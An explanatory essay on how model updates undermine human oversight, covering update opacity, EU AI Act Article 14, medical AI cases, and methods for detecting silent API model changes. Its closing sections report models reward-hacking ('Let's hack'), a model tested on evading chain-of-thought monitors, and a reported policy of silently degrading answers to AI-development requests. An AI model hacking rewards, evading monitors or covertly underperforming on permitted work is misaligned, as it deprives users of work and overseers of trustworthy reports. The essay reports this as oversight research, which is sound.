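# Seeing how an AI model behaves, and how new data changes it, as a basis for human oversight

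## What an overseer needs to see, and why updates make it harder

Hospitals, banks and public authorities use machine-learning models to inform decisions, and the people responsible for those decisions have to supervise the models. A machine-learning model is a program whose outputs depend on its weights, the numbers that a training procedure sets from examples. Human oversight means people's ability to understand such a system well enough to notice its faults, and to correct, override or stop it. That understanding can become outdated when developers retrain a model on new data, often because the cases it is used for no longer resemble its training examples. Each new version may handle familiar cases differently.

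The philosopher Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, describes a doctor who enters a patient's symptoms and history into a diagnostic system, receives a diagnosis and acts on it. The developer then updates the system. When a second patient arrives with the same relevant symptoms and history, the doctor enters them and receives a different diagnosis. The doctor cannot tell from the screen whether the update corrected an old mistake, in which case the first patient may be on the wrong treatment, or introduced a new one, in which case the second patient soon will be.

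Versions of real medical systems do differ in this way. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Transpara, a commercial model that scores mammograms for cancer risk, on the same 117,709 screening examinations from Norway. Of the 737 cancers that screening had found, the old version gave a high risk score to 642 and the newer one to 689, a clear overall gain. But these totals don't show how many cancers the old version flagged and the new one did not. That number could be anywhere from 0 to 48, and a radiologist used to the old version would want to know it.

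### How new data reaches a deployed system

The doctor works with a deployed system, which includes the model, its instructions, memory, data sources and tools, the filters on its outputs, and the software that runs it. A screening system also has a threshold, the score above which it recommends recalling a woman for further tests. An update is any change to the system that can alter its outputs, whether or not the model's weights change.

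The most familiar updates change the model's weights. In retraining, developers fit the model again, usually on old and new examples together. In fine-tuning, they start from the existing weights and continue training on new data. More data does not guarantee a better model. Hatherley cites research in which added data lowered overall accuracy, or accuracy for the worst-served group of patients, and other work in which reordering the training examples produced a substantially different model. Some developers update when somebody reports a problem, and others monitor performance continuously but update in separate steps. A few proposals would feed new data into training continuously, which leaves an overseer little time to learn how any one version behaves. Hospitals that each update their own copy on local data will also end up with systems that share a name but produce different outputs.

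Reinforcement learning on user feedback also changes the weights, but the new data are people's reactions. A developer collects ratings, or choices between two answers, converts them into a score, and trains the model to make higher-scoring outputs more likely. The score measures what users liked, which only partly matches what was correct. A change in who gives the feedback can therefore shift a medical assistant's answers even if the training contained no new medical facts.

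New data can change a model's answers without changing its weights. Many systems built on language models keep notes from earlier conversations, or search a collection of documents and add the passages they find to the model's input before it answers. If a hospital replaces a treatment guideline in that collection, a doctor can type the same question and get a different answer from the same model. The input looks unchanged to her, but the model has received a different passage along with her question. An investigator who kept no copy of that passage may look for the cause in the weights, which did not change.

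A system's behaviour can also change without any change to the system itself, because the cases it receives change. This mismatch between the data a model was trained on and the data it now receives is called dataset shift. Hatherley gives ordinary examples: a hospital installs new record-keeping software that formats the same information differently, a wealthier population moves into the district, or a celebrity's illness brings a wave of patients worried about a rare condition. In breast screening, *Impact of different mammography systems on artificial intelligence performance* (2023) reports that an AI system's recall rate roughly tripled after a software upgrade on the mammography equipment, so each software version needed its own threshold.

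Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran into a similar problem when they tested Google's mammography system at two London screening services, without letting its results affect care. They had set the threshold using data from 2016. In 2023 the system's recall rates were 11.3% and 12.3%, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. After about two weeks the team reset the threshold, and the rates in the following period were 6.7% and 10%. The problem was the threshold, since the model was still as good as before at ranking cancers above healthy cases. Its area under the curve, the probability that a randomly chosen breast with cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen one without, was 0.98 in both the older data and the new deployment.

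Changes in the number of outputs can be hard to interpret. The Epic Sepsis Model alerts hospital staff to possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's alerts in the three weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%, and total alerts rose by 43% although the hospitals held 35% fewer patients. The study did not measure accuracy. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and the remaining patients were sicker, so many of the extra alerts may have been right. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* estimated errors by applying a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 to patients from 2017–2019. Per 100 patients,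 the model missed one more case among the 11 who had sepsis and raised seven more false alarms among the 89 who did not.

### Human oversight as a legal duty

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, makes human oversight a requirement for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* page carries the current wording. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. They must also supply them in such a way that the people assigned to oversight can, "as appropriate and proportionate", do the following:

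- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output, in any particular situation;
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a halt in a safe state.

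Much of this list concerns knowledge, and the powers to override and to stop depend on it. A doctor who cannot tell a bad recommendation from a good one has no sound basis for using either power. The overseer's position in the organisation also matters. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* reports governance practitioners' view that oversight depends on a person with enough AI literacy, training and authority to question an algorithmic decision.

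Article 14 has no clause on comparing one version with the next. The closest it comes is the phrase "unexpected performance", and what an overseer finds unexpected depends largely on what she learned to expect from the previous version. Other parts of the Act settle which changes require a new assessment. The Article 14 duty does not apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI inside products that other EU safety laws already cover. The National Law Review lists medical devices among those products, so the later date would probably apply to the doctor's diagnostic system.

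### Training, inference and update opacity

A system is opaque to people when they cannot get the understanding they need from the information available to them. Hatherley adopts two definitions of opacity from earlier philosophical work and adds one of his own.

A model has training opacity when experts who inspect it cannot say how, in general, its training data produced its weights. Training adjusts the weights slightly for each small batch of examples. The size and direction of each adjustment depend on the weights that earlier batches produced, so the order of the examples affects the final weights. Even a network with two weights would have training opacity if nobody had recorded that order.

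A model has inference opacity when experts cannot say why, in general, it predicts output *y* from input *x*. The obstacle is the model's size. An engineer could print every multiplication between the input and the output, but nobody could follow the printout for a model with millions or billions of weights.

Update opacity occurs when experts cannot say why, in general, the current version of a model predicts *y* from *x* when a previous version predicted a different output, *z*, from the same *x*. Hatherley classes it as a subtype of inference opacity with a time dimension, because it concerns the relation between two versions of a model.

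That classification fits the doctor's question better than the developer's. "Why did it change?" can mean "what does the new version do differently with this patient's data?" or "which new data caused the difference?" A developer might establish that the new version gives more weight to one blood test and still not know which of a hundred thousand new records caused the change. Anyone who has to repair the model needs both answers, so in practice update opacity also involves training opacity.

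Hatherley also argues that the usual explanation methods, which approximate a model's reasoning after the fact, cannot reduce update opacity because each explanation describes only the current version. This claim is too strong, since an analyst who still has the old version can apply the same method to both and compare the results, though the comparison is only as reliable as the method. His argument does hold for a hospital that has only the new version, and for any explanation that doesn't compare the new version with the old one.

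In a later paper, *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) widen the concept from models to whole systems, so that changes to data pipelines, thresholds, interfaces and oversight procedures count when they alter outputs or what the outputs mean to a user. They also require less for a user to be able to "say why". The user must understand enough to identify the main basis of the discrepancy, communicate it and act on it, but doesn't need a complete causal account.

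### The case for seeing across versions

Hatherley argues that people come to rely on a system by using it repeatedly and building a mental model of when its outputs are sound and when to reject them. An update changes some outputs, including some that were right, but the user's mental model stays the same. She may then trust the system where it has become weaker or overrule it where it has improved. If she notices that the versions disagree, she cannot examine the reasons for the change, and she may defer to the new output out of fatigue or because she assumes the latest version is the best. Hatherley cites experiments in which the joint performance of people and models dropped after an update and recovered as users relearned the system. He expects update opacity to lengthen that recovery.

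The early steps of the argument are persuasive and need few philosophical assumptions. The step from "her expectations are out of date" to "she must understand why the system changed" is weaker. Suppose the hospital told its doctors that the new version misses more small tumours in dense breast tissue. They could adjust how much they rely on it the same day, without knowing why it changed. So the argument supports comparing versions more strongly than it supports understanding how the model works. Explanations are useful for a single disputed case and for kinds of patient that nobody thought to test, because comparing versions doesn't help there.

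According to computational reliabilism, a person can be justified in accepting the result of a computation without understanding how it was produced, as long as the process is reliable. Doctors similarly prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully knows, because trials show that they work. On this view, if testing shows that the new version diagnoses better than both the old one and the doctor, she should follow it and leave the reason for the change to engineers.

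Hatherley replies that testing seldom settles whether a model or a doctor is more reliable. A model may do better than doctors across the whole population but worse in the local community, in a protected group or for a particular disease, and there may be no obvious reason to prefer one of these comparisons. He adds that patients' outcomes depend on the doctor and the model together, so a better model can still lead to worse decisions for a while if its users misjudge it.

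The screening and sepsis cases support both sides in part. In London, Kelly and colleagues found that the model's ranking ability was intact but its recall rates were more than double the human reader's, so it did well on one measure of reliability and failed in practice on another. But the team spotted that failure from the recall rates and corrected it by moving a threshold, without having to explain any of the model's outputs. Wong and colleagues recount that the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported too many of them, and the university did not need an account of the model's reasoning to do so either. A record of outputs and outcomes can be enough to notice a problem and stop it.

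A track record stops being enough when outcomes are rare or slow to arrive. The London deployment covered 9,266 cases and contained 73 cancers that screening detected. The same team's retrospective study needed 39 months of follow-up to count the cancers that readers had missed. A developer who updates once a year would have replaced the model about three times before anyone had that evidence about the first version. Reliability is a property of a particular version, so part of the record no longer applies after an update. The reliabilist can answer that a developer may run the new version on old cases whose outcomes are known. This works as long as new patients resemble old ones, but developers usually update because of dataset shift, which means the patients have changed.

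The other objection is that Hatherley applies a double standard. Human experts also change their minds, often without telling colleagues, and medical bodies revise guidelines for reasons that many doctors never read. Hatherley accepts that update opacity does harm wherever it occurs. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, frequent unexplained changes to the guidance on protective equipment confused doctors and reduced their trust in the authorities. But he argues that machines are more worrying. A colleague can answer questions about why she changed her mind, and small changes in what she knows rarely overturn her judgement, whereas a minor update can change a model's response dramatically. Users are also prone to automation bias, and one system can influence millions of decisions at once.

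These replies differ in strength. People's accounts of their own reasons are often unreliable, so a colleague's willingness to answer does not guarantee a true answer. Language models now also produce fluent reasons on request, but those reasons may not report what actually generated the output. Hatherley asserts that human judgement is more stable but does not measure its stability. His best argument is about scale. When one consultant changes her habits, her colleagues keep theirs and may catch her errors, but an update to a shared system reaches every user on the same day, along with any error it introduces. Another reason to ask more of machines is that their earlier versions can be kept. A developer who stored last year's model can consult it about today's patient in seconds, which is impossible with last year's version of a doctor.

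### What meaningful transparency requires

Publishing information about an update does not by itself make the update visible to anyone. Ferrario and Hatherley describe three ways disclosure fails in practice. Sometimes nobody logged the change, so there is nothing usable to disclose. Sometimes the record exists, but it is in technical documentation or another department when the overseer has to decide. And sometimes the overseer has the record but cannot use it, because it is too technical, too abstract or too long for a clinician in the middle of acute care. Ferrario and Hatherley propose thresholds for disclosure because telling everyone about every change would add to that overload.

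Information about a change therefore has to reach the overseer while she can still act on it, and in a form that suits her job. The textbook chapter *Transparency and Accountability* summarises a study of what radiologists wanted to know before trusting an AI system for cancer prognosis. They asked how it performed against human experts, where it was too sensitive, what data had trained it, whether it used information they could not see, and whether it leaned one way compared with their colleagues. Most of these questions go beyond the reasons for any single output. Nearly all of them can also be asked about an update, such as where the system has become too sensitive and what data trained it this time. An account of the current version alone can't answer those questions, so transparency after an update has to include a comparison with the previous version.

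An explanation also has to be faithful, meaning that it must describe what actually produced the output and not merely be plausible. Hatherley cites work in which an explanation method generated reassuring pictures for an untrained model. A false explanation of a change may do more harm than no explanation, because it gives the overseer a reason to stop investigating.

Finally, someone other than the developer must be able to check the account. Hatherley notes that developers often update a model without revising its documentation. Vendors also have a commercial interest in describing updates as improvements. In the London study, Google staff helped evaluate Google's system alongside NHS hospitals, and they openly reported its threshold problem. But a hospital with only a vendor's summary cannot tell whether it is candid or flattering.

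How much an outsider can check depends on what the developer lets her reach. For a language model, the main levels are these.

| Access to | What a person can learn | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Whether two versions respond differently to chosen inputs, and how often each is right where someone knows the correct answer | The cause of a difference, and behaviour on inputs nobody tries |
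| Token probabilities | How strongly the model favoured each possible next token (a word or part of a word), including shifts too small to alter the visible answer | The internal computation behind a shift |
| Activations and weights | Which intermediate numbers differ between versions on a given input, and whether altering them alters the output | Which training examples produced the difference |
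| Training data | What the new version had the chance to learn, including errors and planted examples; together with the weights, estimates of which examples pushed a given output up or down | What the model in fact learned, if the data is all the person has |

The gap between the top two rows is larger than it looks. Suppose an update lowers the probability that a model answers "yes" to a clinical question from 0.90 to 0.80. A tester who sees only randomly sampled answers would need about 200 from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop with a conventional 5% significance test. A tester who sees the probabilities needs only one query to each version. If the system always outputs its most probable token, repeating the question would never reveal the drop, because both versions would answer "yes" every time.

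At every level, comparing the two versions requires the old version, or at least its stored responses, and a record of the full input, including any retrieved passages and notes saved in memory. If a developer deletes the old weights on the day of the update, no one, including the developer's own engineers, can make most of the comparisons in the table.

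## Establishing which version is running and whether it has changed

A version is one fixed state of a model or system that people can name, store and test again. For a deployed system, identifying that state means recording each of the parts below.

| Part | What to record | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A hash of the weight files (a short code that differs if any number in them differs) | Fine-tuning, or quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory |
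| Instructions | The full system prompt, the standing text that the operator places before the user's message | A new rule about tone or forbidden topics |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, which controls how often the system picks a token other than the most probable one; the maximum length of an answer | A lower temperature, which makes answers more uniform |
| Filters | The classifiers that screen inputs and outputs, their thresholds, and what happens to a blocked request | A stricter threshold |
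| Routing | Which model and which server answered each request | Overflow traffic going to a smaller model |
| Serving software and hardware | The program that runs the model, its settings, and the type of chip | A faster way of doing the same arithmetic, with different rounding |

A product name doesn't identify which version of a system is running, because the name can stay the same when parts of the system change. In 2025, for example, users of Grok on the social network X received a system with altered instructions three times, always under the same name. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) note in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that two of these incidents were attributed to rogue employees and the third to a bad update.

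Asking a model what it is doesn't help much in establishing which version is running. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked several open models to identify themselves, and the answers gave at most a family name and a developer. The models answered questions about their size or numerical precision correctly less than 5% of the time, and a one-line system prompt was usually enough to make a model give another company's name.

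### Pinned versions and moving names

Most outsiders reach a language model through an API, an interface that lets their software send it requests. Providers commonly offer two kinds of model name. A pinned name, often ending in a date or version number, is supposed to keep returning the same model. A moving name points to whichever model the provider currently considers the newest or best, so the model can change without the user doing anything. A hospital that tests a system under a moving name may later be using a model it hasn't tested.

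Pinning is the better choice for anyone who has to supervise a system, but it relies on the provider to keep serving the pinned version. In January 2026 the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many weights. Together AI announced the switch in its public changelog, but software that kept requesting the old name would have received the new model's answers. A pin on the model also may not cover the filters, routing or serving software.

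An overseer therefore sometimes has to check from outside whether a model has changed. Sending a question twice and comparing the answers isn't enough, because an unchanged model can answer differently even at a temperature of zero. Other requests on the same server can slightly alter the arithmetic for hers, and successive requests may go to different chips. Chauvin and Le Merrer's team sent the letter "x" to GPT-4.1 for two weeks and found that the probabilities of the next tokens fluctuated around stable averages. To detect a change, the overseer has to show that the new outputs differ from the old ones by more than this ordinary variation.

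### How many questions it takes

The most direct check is a fixed set of questions with known answers, which the tester puts to the system now and again later. Suppose the system used to get 90% right and she wants to know whether it has fallen to 85%. For two independent samples, the standard formula for the number of queries per version is

*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

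Here *p*₁ is 0.90, *p*₂ is 0.85 and *p̄* is their mean, 0.875. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, the risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, the chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The formula gives 686, or roughly 700 queries to each version. With 100 queries per version, the tester would detect the same fall less than one time in five.

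The queries also have to be independent. Asking 100 questions seven times each gives less information than asking 700 different ones, because a system that answers a question correctly once will usually do so again. The 700 queries measure only average accuracy, so to learn whether accuracy fell for one group of patients, she needs about 700 questions about that group. A tester who kept the old version's answers can often use fewer questions by repeating the same ones and counting only the answers that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

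### When a score falls but ability may not have

A well-known early comparison shows how misleading a fixed test can be. In July 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou released *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which compared the March and June versions of GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. In the paper's first release, GPT-4's accuracy at saying whether a number was prime fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June.

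The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in that test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so the score collapsed because the default answer had changed. The test did not show that either version could tell primes from other numbers. A programming test had a similar flaw. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran directly as code dropped sharply, but the June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, and the test counted those answers as failures even when the code was sound.

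The critics were right that the study had not shown a loss of ability, but it had shown a change in behaviour that matters to people who depend on the system. A company whose software expected bare code would have had a broken product in June, however good the code was. The company could fix this in an afternoon by stripping out the formatting marks, whereas lost ability would be a reason to go back to the old version. Chauvin and Le Merrer's team observe that OpenAI had labelled the two versions as different, so the study measured the effects of a declared update and did not have to detect a hidden one.

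### Comparing whole distributions of outputs

Instead of relying on one score, a tester can compare the outputs themselves. A two-sample test estimates how likely two sets of outputs would be to differ this much if they came from the same source. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed such a test for language models in *Model Equality Testing*. The tester collects about ten responses to each of about 25 prompts from a reference, which can be the published weights or the same API at an earlier date, and the same number from the API she wants to check.

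For any two responses to the same prompt, the test counts the positions at which they contain the same token. Averaging these counts gives one similarity within the reference sample, one within the new sample, and one between the two. The test statistic is

*D* = (similarity within reference) + (similarity within new) − 2 × (similarity between them)

If both samples come from the same distribution, *D* should be close to zero. To find out how large *D* can get by chance, the tester shuffles the responses between the two samples many times and recalculates *D* each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce a value at least as large as the original, she concludes that the distributions differ.

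In simulations with about 250 responses per sample, the test had a median power of 77.4% to detect quantisation or a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the text. It was much weaker at detecting a milder loss of precision. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. Because a change in one area can show up in another, the test can help an overseer who doesn't know what the new data contained.

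Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints (addresses at which a company serves a model) that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave outputs that differed from those of the weights Meta had published, and each audit cost less than a dollar. One provider's version of a Llama model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. But distance is a poor guide to harm, since on a programming task it accounted for only about 39% of the variation in how much two endpoints differed in accuracy.

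The 77.4% figure doesn't hold for every model. When Cai and colleagues ran the same test on smaller models quantised to eight bits, its power stayed below 20% and was often near 5%, which is no better than the false-alarm rate. Classifiers they trained to tell a quantised model's text from the original's did no better than guessing, although earlier researchers had used the same approach to tell entirely different models apart with about 98% accuracy. A tester who finds no difference may have used too few samples or the wrong prompts. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used model equality testing on three unofficial resellers of commercial models. They confirmed mismatches at one reseller for models sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5, but warned that a pass doesn't prove a reseller is supplying the model it advertises.

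If the weights are public, a tester can run her own copy and learn more from each paid query. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, take one response per prompt from the API and many from the local copy. They score each response by how far down its tokens fall in the local copy's ranking of likely tokens, then note where the API's score falls among the local ones. If the two models are the same, these positions spread evenly over many prompts, and bunching indicates a difference. With the same number of API queries, the method had more statistical power than model equality testing to detect quantisation, hidden instructions, fine-tuning and replacement with another model. It works with ordinary questions, so a dishonest provider would find it harder to recognise the audit and treat it differently. Outside testers cannot use the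 method on a closed model, because only the developer holds the weights.

### Monitoring cheaply enough to do it every day

A single audit can miss a change that happens the following week, so monitoring has to be cheap enough to repeat. It can be extremely cheap when an API returns token probabilities. In Chauvin and Le Merrer's method, the tester sends the letter "x", requests one token in reply, and records the log probabilities of the top candidates for that token. The tester averages each candidate's log probability over several requests, then compares the averages from two periods.

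The team tested the method on 290 deliberately altered versions of five small open models. It gave an altered model a higher change score than an unaltered one with probability 0.915 (its area under the curve), compared with 0.670 for model equality testing. Hourly checks for a year would cost about $0.14 at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for model equality testing. In more than four months of monitoring 189 real endpoints, the researchers found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights, but had no independent record to check these against. They report that two companies did not reply to them and two said they could not share details.

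Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for model APIs, returned token probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes without them, using "border inputs", which are prompts for which the two most probable first tokens of the answer are almost exactly tied.

The model gives each token a raw score, and for two leading tokens the probability of the first is 1 / (1 + e^(−*g*/*T*)), where *g* is the gap between their scores and *T* is the temperature. If the scores are tied, each token appears half the time. If an update then opens a gap of 0.05, the first token's probability at a temperature of 1 rises only to 51%, which would take thousands of queries to detect. At a temperature of 0.01 it rises to 99%, and a few queries are enough. If the two tokens were not nearly tied before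 the update, lowering the temperature hides the change.

To find border inputs, the tester sends many very short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that get more than one answer. The tester then samples up to five of them 50 times each as a reference, and sends each one three times at every later check. On altered open models, the method reached an area under the curve of 0.9, with hourly checks costing about $2.20 a year. Model equality testing at the same temperature reached 0.61. The method found border inputs on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. In a separate 23-day trial on 53 endpoints, it detected eight lasting changes, including Together AI's redirection of a Mistral model name.

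Replacing one model with another is much easier to detect than a small update. Models have stable and distinctive preferences when told to choose at random, and Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) use these to identify a model in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* They give the model five prompts that each require a choice from a short list, such as numbers, letters or colours, collect 50 answers to each, and compare the frequencies with a stored profile of the genuine model. For the four models whose costs they calculated, one audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048 and gave the correct verdict more than 99.5% of the time.

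That percentage averages one honest case with 15 substitutions for each model. A test that wrongly flagged an honest provider 5% of the time would score only about 0.3 percentage points lower, but anyone who ran it daily would get around 18 false alarms a year. The test also reacts to changes other than substitution. When Miao and colleagues kept the same DeepSeek model but added an instruction, such as to answer directly or in lower case, the test reported a mismatch in at least 99% of audits.

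No method that uses only outputs can determine whether a mismatch comes from new weights, a new instruction or a new chip. The smaller tests are best used as alarms, to show an overseer when to run a larger test on the cases she cares about.

### Two changes that did not come from new training data

In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made its Claude models give worse answers. Chauvin and Lalanne's team, citing the company's postmortem, reports that the faults went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. One cause was a routing error that sent requests to misconfigured servers. The affected users had requested the right model, and an investigator would not have found the cause in its training data.

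The sample-size calculation helps explain how such a large fault could stay hidden. If affected requests were, say, 30 percentage points less likely to get a correct answer, overall accuracy would have fallen by only about five points at the peak, when 16% of requests were affected. A tester would have needed roughly 700 queries before and 700 during the peak to detect that drop. A log of which server answered each request would have made the fault far easier to find, because an engineer could have compared the servers directly.

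The second case was deliberate. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Its system card, the document describing the model's tests and safeguards, said that Claude would, without notifying the user, "limit effectiveness" on requests to help build other advanced AI models (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). Researchers objected strongly to this policy.

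Accounts of the mechanism differ. Fortune (2026) described the system as defaulting to a less capable model. IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* reported that it silently degraded the answers without explicitly switching to another model, which fits the card's wording better. Users would have had trouble distinguishing the two mechanisms, since both produced weaker answers under Fable 5's name.

Anthropic backed down within two days. It told Fortune that it was changing these safeguards "to make them visible". In a statement to WIRED, quoted by Willison, it apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". It said in a post on X, reproduced by WinBuzzer (2026), that flagged requests would now fall back to an older model, Opus 4.8, and that users would see this every time.

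The monitoring methods described above would probably not have revealed the original policy. Their prompts are single letters, fragments of text or requests to pick a number, while the safeguard applied to questions about building AI models. The safeguard was also in place from the day of release, so there was no earlier version of Fable 5 to compare with. Outsiders learned of it because Anthropic had disclosed it, though in a long technical document that few users would read.

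According to Anthropic's current help page, when a request to Fable 5 or its successor, Fable 5.1, falls back to another model, a notice appears and a label on the response names the model that answered. The safety checks that trigger a fallback cover everything the model reads, including saved memory, files and search results, so adding a document to a hospital's collection could change which model answers. Because one conversation can contain answers from two models, whoever keeps the record has to store the label with each answer.

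## Explaining how the current version produces its answers

To explain why an update changed a diagnosis, an analyst must first explain how each version reaches its answer. If she is wrong about either version, she may see a difference that doesn't exist or miss one that does. She can read the reasoning a version writes before answering. If she has access to the weights, she can also examine the version's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input, and try to break them into parts that people can name.

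Any of these methods can produce an explanation that sounds right but is wrong. To test whether an explanation is faithful, the analyst changes the supposed cause and checks whether the answer changes. Suppose a system recommends a low dose of a drug, apparently because the patient's kidneys work poorly. The analyst replaces the kidney result with a normal one, changes nothing else and runs the system again. If the recommended dose stays low, the explanation was wrong or at least incomplete. The same test works on a sentence of written reasoning or on a number inside the model.

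### Reading the chain of thought

A chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. The model produces it one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the text can affect the answer. In reasoning models, developers strengthen this effect with reinforcement learning, which makes reasoning that leads to good answers more likely. They typically score only the final answer.

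The simplest way to test a chain of thought is to edit it. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes early experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, added mistakes or paraphrased it. If the model gives the same answer without half of its reasoning, that half probably did not determine the answer. If an added arithmetic mistake carries through to the answer, the model was relying on that step. A paraphrase should not change the answer, and if it does, the original wording carried information that a human reader would overlook.

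Editing can't reveal a cause that the text leaves out, so researchers also plant hints. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an added line such as "a professor thinks the answer is C". They keep the cases in which the answer moves to C and calculate

disclosure rate = (answers that moved to the hint and whose reasoning mentions it) / (all answers that moved to the hint)

Outputs vary from run to run, so some answers would have changed to C without a hint. A careful tester therefore also repeats the original question to see how often that happens. In a hospital, the hint might be a referring doctor's guess in the patient's notes. If a model adopts the guess and then justifies it from the blood tests, the doctor reading its reasoning will mistake the repeated guess for an independent second opinion.

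*Lie to Me* summarises a comparison in which three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than their non-reasoning counterparts. The comparison used only one kind of hint, which invited the model to agree with somebody's opinion. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. One sign is a model answering "yes" to two contradictory questions and supporting each "yes" with a different line of argument. Reasoning models did better here too, but were still not entirely faithful.

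### The dispute over monitoring

A chain of thought can be useful for oversight even if it is incomplete. It is monitorable to the extent that a reader can detect misbehaviour from it, which depends on whether the incriminating part appears. Monitorability is different from faithfulness, and *Lie to Me* cites work in which models appeared faithful but were hard to monitor because their reasoning omitted key factors.

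*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues for relying on this text as one layer of protection. Researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute contributed to the paper, which proposes automated monitors that read a model's reasoning and flag suspicious cases for the developer to block or review.

Their main argument is about the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. While a Transformer computes one token, information moves up through a fixed number of layers and cannot return to an earlier one. A result from a late layer can reach the early layers again only if the model writes it down as a token and processes that token as input. A long enough series of steps, each depending on the last, therefore has to pass through the text. They expect people to be able to read this text because models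 first learn to use words from human writing.

They also point out that models often write down their reasoning even when they don't need to. In tests, models that exploited flaws in their scoring sometimes wrote "Let's hack" first. Monitors that read this reasoning can catch more misbehaviour than monitors that see only actions.

This argument has acknowledged gaps. Some harmful acts need little reasoning, and even on a hard task the harmful part of the reasoning may stay in the activations while the text looks innocent. A suspicious passage in the chain of thought is therefore a good reason to investigate, but the absence of one is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

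They also warn that ordinary development decisions could make the text less informative. If developers greatly expand reinforcement learning that scores only final answers, the reasoning may drift away from readable English. If they score the reasoning for looking safe, it may look safe but no longer reflect how the model reached its answer. Even training that scores only answers can affect the reasoning, since the same weights produce both. The authors make no recommendation on showing chains of thought to users, because showing them could pressure developers to tidy them up.

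An update can bring any of these changes, so an overseer can't assume that a new version's reasoning is as informative as the old one's. Korbak and colleagues want developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to deploy a model. If monitorability falls during training, a developer might go back to an earlier saved version.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes inexpensive measures of two aspects of a model's written reasoning. Legibility is whether a reader can follow the text, and coverage is whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Another language model scores both. Good scores would not be enough for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use. According to *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025), developers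 would also have to establish what dangerous things a model can do without writing any reasoning.

The concern about updates became concrete in September 2026, when OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The model card calls the decrease "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI adds that its findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that overall Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. OpenAI still monitors chains of thought, but concludes that it also needs auditing techniques that don't depend on them.

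This matters when comparing versions. In the same overview, OpenAI reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI doesn't state there how far the flags depended on the chain of thought. Suppose an old and a new version each misbehave 100 times, but the new version's reasoning reveals less, so a monitor catches 80 cases from the old version and only 40 from the new one. The flags have halved even though the behaviour is the same. OpenAI's other tests make it more likely that Astra's behaviour did improve, but the fall in flags alone could not establish that. A developer would also have to run the monitor on known cases of misbehaviour from each version and compare how many it catches.

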